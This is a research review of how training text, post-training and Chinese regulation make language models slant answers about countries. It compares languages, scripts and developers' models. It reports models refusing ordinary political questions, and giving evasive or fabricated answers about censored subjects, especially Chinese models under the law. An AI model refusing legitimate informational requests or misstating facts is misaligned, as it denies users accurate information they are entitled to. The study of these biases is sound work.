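| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, it is a democratic country |

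The effect was strongest in Chinese and appeared in other languages to the extent that they share characters with it, as expected if tokens carry the influence. It was clear in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, less so in Korean, and somewhat present in English. The researchers repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusions.

The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, so a slightly warmer tone counts as much as a reversal. When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own instead of comparing two, scripted news still had the largest effect. The experiment exaggerates the influence in one respect, because the model was trained on the Chinese articles last, and models tend to be more affected by their most recent training text. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of words. The experiment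 therefore shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted ChatGPT's.

### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT to find out, but they can check whether commercial models give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, as the experiment would lead us to expect.

In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, for example whether China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Without knowing which answer had originally been in Chinese, nine research assistants chose the one that reflected better on the leader, institution or country in question. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time when the question was about China and 52.8% of the time when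 it was about another country.

The researchers then used language models to rate the answers, which let them test more systems. Claude Opus's answer about China was more favourable in Chinese 88.2% of the time, GPT-4o's 84.0%, GPT-3.5's 72.6% and Claude Sonnet's 68.8%. The larger model from each company had the larger gap, so greater capability did not reduce it. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Correcting the ratings with a sample of human ones made little difference.

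Because questions that researchers invent may differ from those that people ask, Waight and colleagues also tested the models on 822 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat begin with a request about Chinese politics. About half of those requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30% were for information or an opinion. A slanted essay may reach more people than a slanted answer, since someone other than the user will read it.

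Only the language of the question changed in these comparisons, so it caused the difference in the answers. The comparisons can't show why, but possible reasons include state media in the training text and post-training that differs between languages.

The choice of model also matters, sometimes more than the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, which covers 145 political questions, reports that refusal rates differed more between Chinese and foreign models than between languages.

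### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media shapes what models say about China, it should also shape what they say about other countries whose governments control the press. To test this, Waight and colleagues looked for countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that no other country's media would dominate the text in that language. They found 37 that also met their other requirements, such as adequate machine translation. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about 134 questions on each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. They then compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

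The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was the more favourable one. In countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

This study is correlational. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and more democratic, so their governments may deserve better reviews in English. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The pattern held when they replaced English with Spanish as the language of comparison, and mostly held with Chinese. It largely disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so models are not just more polite about all governments when answering in Turkmen or Vietnamese. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, particularly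 in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

Only ten of the 37 countries in the sample fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom, where the evidence matters most. The language rule excludes Russia and the Arab states, which are among the cases that people worry about.

### Newer models

Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of them on current models and published the results on a companion website. The main findings held. Every current model they tested gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to be more positive in Chinese than the older ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This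 correlation is strong, but it does not establish what causes the pattern.

The newer models also completed the phrases from state-coordinated media much more often than the older ones had, so two years of improvements and safety work have not removed the material. The increase does not necessarily mean that developers now use more state text, because larger models memorise more text of every kind. Among nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages, and its English answers contained official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy".

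### Simplified and Traditional characters

Comparisons between Chinese and English depend on translation. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing Simplified and Traditional Chinese. People in mainland China write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but the character codes differ, so a model can associate each script with different training text.

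They were interested in censored text, including what remains online after deletion and self-censorship. They searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, such as government sites and state media, and found pages from 325 of them. They then asked seven American models to "tell me about" more than 1,100 sensitive subjects in both scripts, ten times each. The subjects included words that Chinese platforms block and the names of 500 people whom the Chinese government had detained. As a control, they asked about 491 harmless nouns.

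When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described their language, festivals and farming, and ended with a sentence about tense relations with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it spent most of the answer on surveillance, mass detention and what it called genocide. Neither answer is fully balanced, because the first omits the main reason the Uyghurs are in the news and the second states a disputed legal judgement as fact.

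Across all the subjects, the results were less uniform. The researchers built a classifier to distinguish text in Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, from text in Chinese Wikipedia. On a separate set of news articles, it correctly distinguished Chinese state media from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* 91% of the time. For four of the seven models, it labelled significantly more of the answers in Simplified characters as censored. The Simplified answers were also significantly more neutral in tone for four models, though not the same four. A third measure, based on which adjectives the models associated with each subject, showed a difference for three models.

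Ahmed and colleagues also count any significant difference in refusals as possible evidence of censorship bias. This test is too lenient toward their hypothesis, because five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters, which are used in the places with freer speech. The tone and classifier results are more persuasive.

The difference in tone still appeared in six of the seven models when the researchers wrote the question in English and told the model to answer in one script or the other. So the language of the answer also affects its tone, which matters to anyone who uses a chatbot to write for Chinese readers.

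### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 scores. The statements come in pairs, one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian. In the pair on Crimea, one statement is that Russia has a legitimate claim because of its historical ties, and the other is that Ukraine has one because of its recognised borders. A language's balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average for the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

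The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but the strength of the lean varied. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker would thus get roughly the same verdict, but the Ukrainian speaker would get it in a much stronger form.

Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared these averages with public opinion, UN votes and aid. Countries whose languages produced answers less favourable to Ukraine tended to have more people with a good opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). They also tended to support Ukraine less in UN votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and to give it less aid relative to the size of their economies (0.71 across 41 donors). All three models showed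 the same broad pattern, and leaving out any one pair of statements barely changed it.

Poor understanding of some languages could account for part of this. A model that understands a language poorly may give lukewarm scores to both sides, which moves the balance towards zero. Because the balance favours Ukraine in every language, this would look like a shift towards Russia. The countries at that end of the scale include the Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives and Laos, whose languages make up little of the web. But this is a poor explanation for Russian and Mandarin, because models are trained on plenty of text in both. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda reaches models through their training text, but did not examine any training text and presents this as one possibility.

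### Taiwan in Chinese and English

On Taiwan the evidence is weaker, because Ko's test has only ten questions and the legislator marked the answers personally, with a second reader for unclear cases. Six of the ten American models passed fewer questions in Chinese than in English, three did equally well in both, and one did better in Chinese. GPT-4o, for instance, passed eight in Chinese and all ten in English. Ko found that failed answers in Chinese more often included phrases like "from the perspective of the People's Republic of China" and attributes this to mainland text in the training data. That fits the findings of Waight and colleagues, but no American model's gap was larger than two questions or statistically significant.

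Three Chinese models instead did better in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each passed one more question in Chinese. Ko suspects that their developers tuned the English answers to spread Beijing's position abroad, but calls this idea speculative.

A simpler explanation may be that Ko wrote all the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan. If Ahmed and colleagues are right about scripts, the models would have drawn more on Taiwanese text than they would have for questions in Simplified characters. Ko lists the lack of a comparison with Simplified characters as a limitation and expects that they would produce answers closer to Beijing's view. The numbers are also too small to support a theory about propaganda. DeepSeek Chat's gap is the only one that passes Ko's significance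 test (p = 0.046), but that test uses an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions, and the exact version gives p = 0.125.

### Do models just reflect what speakers think?

People who write in Chinese may, on average, think better of the Chinese government than people who write in English. If they do, a model trained only on freely written text in both languages, with no state media, would still answer differently in each. This explanation predicts the match that Chupilkin found between models' answers and public opinion. The comparison of scripts does not rule it out, because asking about harmless nouns controls for general differences between the mainland and Taiwan but not for differences in political opinion.

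The best check is the Llama experiment's comparison of scripted and unscripted news articles from the same country and years, in the same language and on similar topics. If the model had only absorbed the outlook of Chinese journalists, the two sets should have shifted it about equally. The scripted articles shifted it further, which suggests that the government's own wording had an additional effect.

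However, this control compares one kind of state-controlled text with another, and neither shows what people in China would write without censorship. Training on ordinary web pages also made Llama more favourable to the government. That part of the shift could come from sincere opinion, censorship, or official phrases that the matching missed. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments can recreate a commercial model trained without text shaped by state media control.

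The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because governments control the media to change what people believe. Where they succeed, the state's message and the public's sincere opinion are the same. A user who asks in Chinese gets the same answer either way, but a developer has good reason to remove scripted articles from its training data and much less reason to remove the opinions of ordinary Chinese speakers.

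Training text may contribute to slant without being its main cause. Bladon and Bent attribute slant mainly to post-training. In the Llama experiment, the scripted articles made less difference to the answers when Waight and colleagues did the post-training in Chinese instead of English, which suggests that post-training can at least dampen the effect of the text.

A developer could also hide the gap between languages without removing its cause, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers. A test that compares languages would then show no gap. But the state text would still be in the training data, and Chinese speakers would receive answers with whatever slant the English text has.

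## How a developer's post-training moves a model for or against countries

Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 as a base model and as an assistant, which it made by post-training the base model. In the conflict stories by Bladon and Bent, the base model showed no clear preference for or against China, while the assistant favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The difference therefore comes from post-training.

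### How ratings can teach a preference nobody wrote down

Post-training usually has two steps. In the first, the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers written by people or generated by another model. In the second, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score well.

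Suppose raters compare two accounts of a collision at sea, one based on the Chinese coastguard's version and the other on the Japanese coastguard's. Their only instruction, which mentions neither country, is to choose the account with the more credible sources. Raters in Shanghai and Osaka may well disagree about which sources are more credible. If the raters choose the Chinese account 60% of the time, a standard reward model learns to score it higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

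The next step can amplify this. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. If training reached its optimum, the preference between the two answers would become

new log-odds = old log-odds + (difference in reward) / β,

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, a difference of 0.41 adds about 2 to the log-odds. A model that started with no preference would then favour the Chinese version at odds of between 7 and 8 to 1, although the raters had favoured it by only 3 to 2. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how a mild lean among raters can become a strong one in the model.

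Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found national preferences in the reward model Starling 7B. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling score 181 countries as answers. Across the 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, Starling's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American public opinion. Starling had learned from comparisons made by GPT-4, so a developer can give a model one public's view of the world without hiring any raters from that country.

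But the assistant that Starling's developers trained with this reward model ranked countries much as its base model did, not as the reward model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up during training. The second term in the formula above matters only for the kinds of answers that the training scores.

They did find a broader shift when they compared models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Meta's Llama 2 base model agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The assistant trained from it agreed more with Americans, by 3.5 points. Agreement with Americans also grew relative to agreement with respondents in China and Jordan, but not significantly relative to those in Germany or Australia. These shifts were small, but they went in the same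 direction in all the post-training procedures the researchers examined.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent's test covers a base model and an assistant from each of seven companies, in English, French and Chinese. The models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. The stories pair eight countries in every combination, for 28 pairs. The results below come from the 31 of 79 stories that passed the researchers' check for coherent answers. They are log-odds from the English tests, and a positive number means the model favours China.

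| Chinese model | Base model | Assistant | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's score rises by 3.06 from the base model to the assistant, which multiplies the odds by about 21. Bladon and Bent describe this change as an 18-fold shift, but about 18 to 1 is the assistant's odds at its score of +2.91.

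Post-training moved all three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models moved in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country or region. The exception is Yi, which has a Chinese developer but moved slightly against China. Qwen is the only assistant that clearly favours China. Baichuan's score is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and GLM's post-training removed most of its base model's preference against China.

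Qwen's preference for China is just as strong in stories about trade or airspace as in stories about sovereignty or nuclear programmes. It varies with the opponent, averaging over +4 against Japan and the United States but only +0.78 against Indonesia. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, while Mistral favoured Bretherland most. Qwen's preference therefore goes beyond memorised claims about China's foreign policy.

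Telling Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved" reduced its preference on the question of who acted more justifiably from +3.09 to +1.37, which lowers the odds from about 22:1 to about 4:1. A deployer that adds such an instruction to its system prompt can therefore still end up with a slanted product.

Language can also change whether a model favours a country. Mistral's assistant scored France at −1.46 in English and +0.45 in French. In French, six of the seven assistants had positive scores for France, and Google's Gemma scored higher than Mistral, at +0.57. These scores contradict Bladon and Bent's claim that Mistral's was the only case in which an assistant favoured France. Mistral stands out for the size of its change, 1.91, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. But it is the only French model in the test, so its results can't show whether French developers'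 models generally behave this way.

### Does post-training create the slant?

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. The evidence for this is good for Qwen but much weaker for language models in general.

Seven companies are a small sample. If each model had an even chance of moving either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A second test, which accounts for the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032. Both tests include GLM, whose base model behaves so differently from the others that the researchers suspect it had already received some post-training. Without GLM, five of six models moved in the expected direction, and the first test gives p = 0.22.

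The scoring also affects the results. Yi's assistant often starts its answer with an opening bracket. Before the researchers corrected for this, Yi appeared to move towards China, which would have removed the only exception.

"The developer's side" may also not be the right description for the Western models, because the test counts any move against China as a move towards a Western developer's side. In English, Mistral's assistant moved against China but also disfavoured France, its developer's own country. Mistral's scores are also unreliable, because its assistant gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.09 in English, compared with about 0.6 in French and Chinese. Part of the apparent effect of language could therefore come from the change in answer format.

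The most important doubt concerns the base models, which have not learned to answer questions. They may have picked up a view of China from their training text that a choice between two letters doesn't reveal. Most of them chose A or B almost every time, but that doesn't show that they connected the letter to what they had learned about the country. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule out that post-training teaches a model to express a preference it already had, rather than creating one.

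The findings also don't show which part of post-training is responsible, or whether any company intended the result. Alibaba could have deliberately trained Qwen to defend China, or the preference could be a side effect of training it to be helpful and cautious. Companies publish too little about their post-training for outsiders to tell which. The findings may not apply to current commercial models, which are newer and much larger than the ones tested. Baichuan 2 dates from 2023 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024.

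### The same policy with a different backer

A model can also take sides when no one asks it to choose between countries. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate two policies from 0 to 100. One would create a shared digital platform for customs paperwork, and the other a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Only one sentence in the descriptions changed, which named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. Each model rated each combination ten times, giving only a number. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment, asking for a short justification as well.

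| Model | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with reasons | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasons | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
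| DeepSeek Chat, number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat, with reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

In both versions, the three American models gave lower ratings to policies backed by China or Russia. DeepSeek rated policies from the four backers almost equally until it had to give reasons, and then its rating fell by 23 points for China and 33 for Russia. Gemini rated policies backed by either country less harshly when it had to give reasons. A company that tests its model in only one of these ways could therefore miss a slant or exaggerate it.

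A lower rating may reflect a reasonable concern rather than prejudice. A government might have good reason to worry about sharing details of its cyberattacks on a platform that Russia supports, and a careful human analyst would probably mention that concern. Claude's ratings partly fit this explanation. Compared with American backing, Russian backing lowered the customs platform's rating by only 1 point but lowered the cyber platform's by about 29.

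Gemini's penalty for Russian support is harder to defend, because it was about 49 points whether the policy concerned cyberattacks or export paperwork. The description of the export policy said that existing national tariff rules would stay unchanged, and it presented Russia as a supporter of the policy, not as the operator of the platform. A penalty this large for export paperwork looks more like a general bias against Russia than an assessment of risk.

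Even Claude's caution depends on whose risks count. The United States also spies on other countries, as Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks showed. An official in Brazil might want to know about that before joining an American-backed cyber platform, but the models mostly treated American support as a sign of credibility. Chupilkin accepts that a backer's identity can be relevant to whether a policy will work. He objects that the models bring in this judgement without being asked and without disclosing how much weight they give it. His standard is reasonable because it lets a model warn users about Russia as long as the warning is visible.

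The experiment didn't test proposals with no backer or with a less controversial one, such as Brazil, so it can't show whether the models penalise China and Russia or give extra credit to the United States and the EU. It also tested only finished models, so the effect could come from training text, post-training or both.

### How much the developer's country predicts

If post-training transmits a developer's outlook, models from the same country should have similar slants. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested this on 19 models from eight countries. They asked each model to "tell me about" 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person. Asking for descriptions resembles normal use more than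 a questionnaire does, though a slanted model may rate a flattering description as neutral.

Buyl and colleagues found that American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Soviet leaders. The developer and the language both differ in this comparison, so language could account for part of the gap. Differences between regions remained when the researchers averaged over languages, but they did not try to identify the causes.

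A model can favour its home country more than other models do without preferring it to other countries. For *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models in March 2025 to rate world leaders and countries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did, but it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi. Of the places it rated in English, Taiwan and Japan scored highest. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok gave Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, a high rating, although Elon Musk, the head of its developer, was criticising him at the time.

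Models sometimes favor the account of a country that is a rival of their developer's. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, wrote neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, each with two national viewpoints, and asked four models whether one viewpoint, both or neither was correct. The Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American viewpoint in 64% of disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union. In disputes between the United States and China, it chose the American viewpoint 71% of the time and the Chinese one 14% of the time. The Chinese model Qwen chose the American viewpoint in 31% of the disputes between the United States and China and the Chinese one in 21%, and most often answered that both were correct.

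These percentages are imprecise because the dataset has only 14 events between the United States and China, and each model judged them three times. Qwen favoured the American side in 13 answers and the Chinese side in 9. Salnikov and colleagues also used other language models to draft some of the viewpoints, and the American ones may have been more persuasive. When the researchers labelled each viewpoint with its country, GigaChat's preference for the American side disappeared and it usually answered that both were correct, so the preference may have come more from the arguments than from a bias toward the United States.

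Differences between models from the same country can be larger than differences between countries. For *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and OpenBabylon, a start-up that adapts AI models, asked 27 open-weight models 2,803 questions about Ukraine in English. Each question had four possible answers, representing a pro-Ukrainian view, "Western neutrality", Russian propaganda and ignorance. On average, Canadian models chose the pro-Ukrainian answer 30.8% of the time, French models 26.7%, American models 25.4% and Chinese models 22.1%. Yet among the American models, two of Microsoft's Phi models chose it at least 38% of the time, while a third chose it at most 18% of the time. That gap of at least 20 percentage points is more than twice the 8.7-point gap between the Canadian and Chinese averages.

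The pro-Ukrainian shares also depend on how Texty.org.ua worded the answers. Some pro-Ukrainian options used emotional language, such as praise for Crimean Tatars' "unwavering strength", and the outlet acknowledges that this may have steered models towards options that sounded more balanced. Grouping the models by country is also imprecise, because some were developed in more than one country. One "Chinese" model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further, and one "American" model is a version of Google's Gemma that a Bulgarian institute adapted for Ukrainian. The Gemma version is in the wrong group if post-training matters as much as Bladon and Bent believe, while the Llama version is in the wrong group if training text matters more.

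The largest test of developer origin found no effect. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Both groups of models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others, although the researchers had expected each model to favour its developer's country. This lean was small, with refusal rates differing by less than two percentage points between the American and Chinese sides. The test also measured only refusals, and a model that helps both sides can still describe them differently.

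The UN voting test supports the same conclusion, since neither DeepSeek nor the American models voted like their developers' governments. Chupilkin suggests that models may respond to the principles in a resolution's text, while governments vote according to their strategic interests. If so, an American developer's model can repeatedly disagree with the US government even if no one trained it to.

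A model's country of origin seems to matter most on questions in which Beijing has a direct stake. Buyl and colleagues found the clearest differences over China's domestic critics, and in the balanced-keying test by Guey and colleagues, the gap between Chinese and American models was largest on Taiwan. Chinese law on chatbot output is one possible reason, but it would not easily explain why Qwen's answers favor China in an invented dispute over a stray aircraft. Testing a model is therefore far more informative than knowing where its developer is based.

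### Training text or post-training?

Waight and colleagues found that scripted Chinese news makes a model's answers more favourable to China. Bladon and Bent found that a base model from a Chinese company was neutral until post-training. Both findings can be true, although they seem to conflict.

The two experiments varied different stages of training. Waight and colleagues trained several copies of Llama on different Chinese texts and then gave them all the same post-training, so the differences between the copies came from the texts. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training, with the earlier training text unchanged. Each experiment shows that the stage it varied can affect a model's answers, but does not rule out an effect from the other stage.

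The two studies also asked about different things. Waight and colleagues asked open questions about China, such as whether it is an autocracy, a subject that scripted news covers often. Bladon and Bent asked which of two countries was right in an invented incident, and left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese state media repeat fixed positions. A model trained on the *People's Daily* could learn to call China a democracy without learning which country to blame for a collision at sea.

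Bladon and Bent's own results contain some evidence that training text matters. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction only about 1.6% of the time. After post-training, five of the seven were still more favourable to China in Chinese, and the average effect of switching to Chinese was not significantly larger than in the base models. The effect of language thus seems to begin before post-training. However, the translated Chinese stories imitate the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style could also explain the more pro-Chinese answers.

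The two stages are not fully separate either. Developers often build reward models from base models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces systematic differences in what reward models value to the base models they were built from. The paper studies values in general, not attitudes to countries, but a preference between countries could carry over in the same way. It could also spread through example answers and ratings generated by another company's model, as GPT-4 did for Starling. In both cases, a slant that began in training text would enter during post-training, and comparing the model before and after would make post-training look like the only source.

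A better experiment would train copies of one base model with and without scripted news, try two kinds of post-training on each copy, and ask all the resulting models both sets of questions. Waight and colleagues did part of this by varying the language of the post-training. Bladon and Bent recommend testing OLMo, an open model family whose developer publishes versions from successive stages of training. Testing those versions would help show whether the preference appears when the model is trained on example answers or when it is trained on ratings.

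The evidence so far suggests that a developer has to check both pre-training and post-training. A company that took Qwen's base model and did its own post-training would start close to neutral on Bladon and Bent's stories, but it would still inherit whatever the base model had learned about China's government from official text. If the company had Alibaba's assistant write the example answers to save money, it could also bring back the preference it had avoided.

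## How Chinese regulation shapes the answers of Chinese models

Chinese law limits what a chatbot may output, and therefore what a developer can reward in post-training. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since 15 August 2023 to services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They bind any organisation that provides such a service, whether it developed the model or only deploys it.

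### From the law to the test questions

Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity. An answer that calls Taiwan a country could break the rules on the nation's image and national unity. The article also calls for companies to make answers more accurate, but it doesn't specify what a chatbot should do when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

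Under Article 9, a provider bears the legal responsibility of a content producer for what its model generates. When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes general-purpose chatbots. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

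The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, describes what an assessment should involve. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. It sets out how to build three banks of test questions, which need updating at least once a month:

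| Question bank | Minimum size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks that the standard lists |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The 17 risks that concern political and other prohibited content, or discrimination |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | China's system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects |

At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of the 31 risks. Eight of the risks largely repeat the prohibitions in Article 4, while others cover areas such as privacy and trade secrets. The threshold applies to what the model itself generates, before other software alters it. A company that relied only on a keyword filter could therefore fail, so companies have a reason to train the restrictions into the model.

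The questions that a model should not refuse probably affect slant just as much. A chatbot would fail this part of the test if it declined every question about China's political system, and it could fail another part if it criticised the system, so the safest reply is to give the official account.

The standard also applies to training text. A company has to check a sample from each source before collecting from it, and skip the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". A Taiwanese news site could fail this check because of a small share of its articles. The company also has to balance foreign text with domestic text, and "foreign" includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

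The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, consider it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements while its AI companies compete so fiercely. But the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, intervenes in how companies build their models. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu quote its report on a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" that ran from April to July 2025. The regulator says that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for its web crawling, and that 360 and DeepInsight made their systems more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, but the report shows what it wanted companies to change.

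By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on a filed model had registered with local offices. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025, so registrations more than doubled in ten months. Applications already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

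### What nine models did with 145 questions

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models withhold more political information than others. They wrote 145 requests of the form "Please tell me about...", on subjects ranging from the Tiananmen "Tank Man" to the Charity Law. They took the subjects from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Pan and Xu put the requests to four Chinese and five American models, generally in 100 separate conversations per model, shuffling the order each time. Seven of the models date from 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o from 2025.

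| Model | Refusal rate in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Three GPT and two Llama 2 models | 0% to 2.8% |

An answer counted as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human judgements more than 90% of the time. The gap between Baichuan and GPT-4o is far too large for the rule's errors to explain.

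Most refusals concerned China's internal politics. Baichuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues, protests and religion. It refused sovereignty questions, such as those about Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea, less often, and seldom refused questions about leaders and policies. The other Chinese models showed a similar order. A high refusal rate on this test is therefore fairly weak evidence of how a model treats disputes between states.

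Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out the key facts. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Such answers took one of three forms:

- **Refutation** disputes the premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist.
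- **Avoidance** leaves out the main point. An answer about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and instead explained that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".
- **Fabrication** replaces the facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

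The evidence on inaccuracy is weaker than the evidence on refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range. Fabrication is also hard to attribute to a rule, because models often invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training text. Censorship could still cause fabrication indirectly if it removed text about those people from the web.

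Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. But in the appendix to *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, the remaining answers from ChatGLM and DeepSeek are about as long as GPT-4's or longer.

### Could something other than the law explain the refusals?

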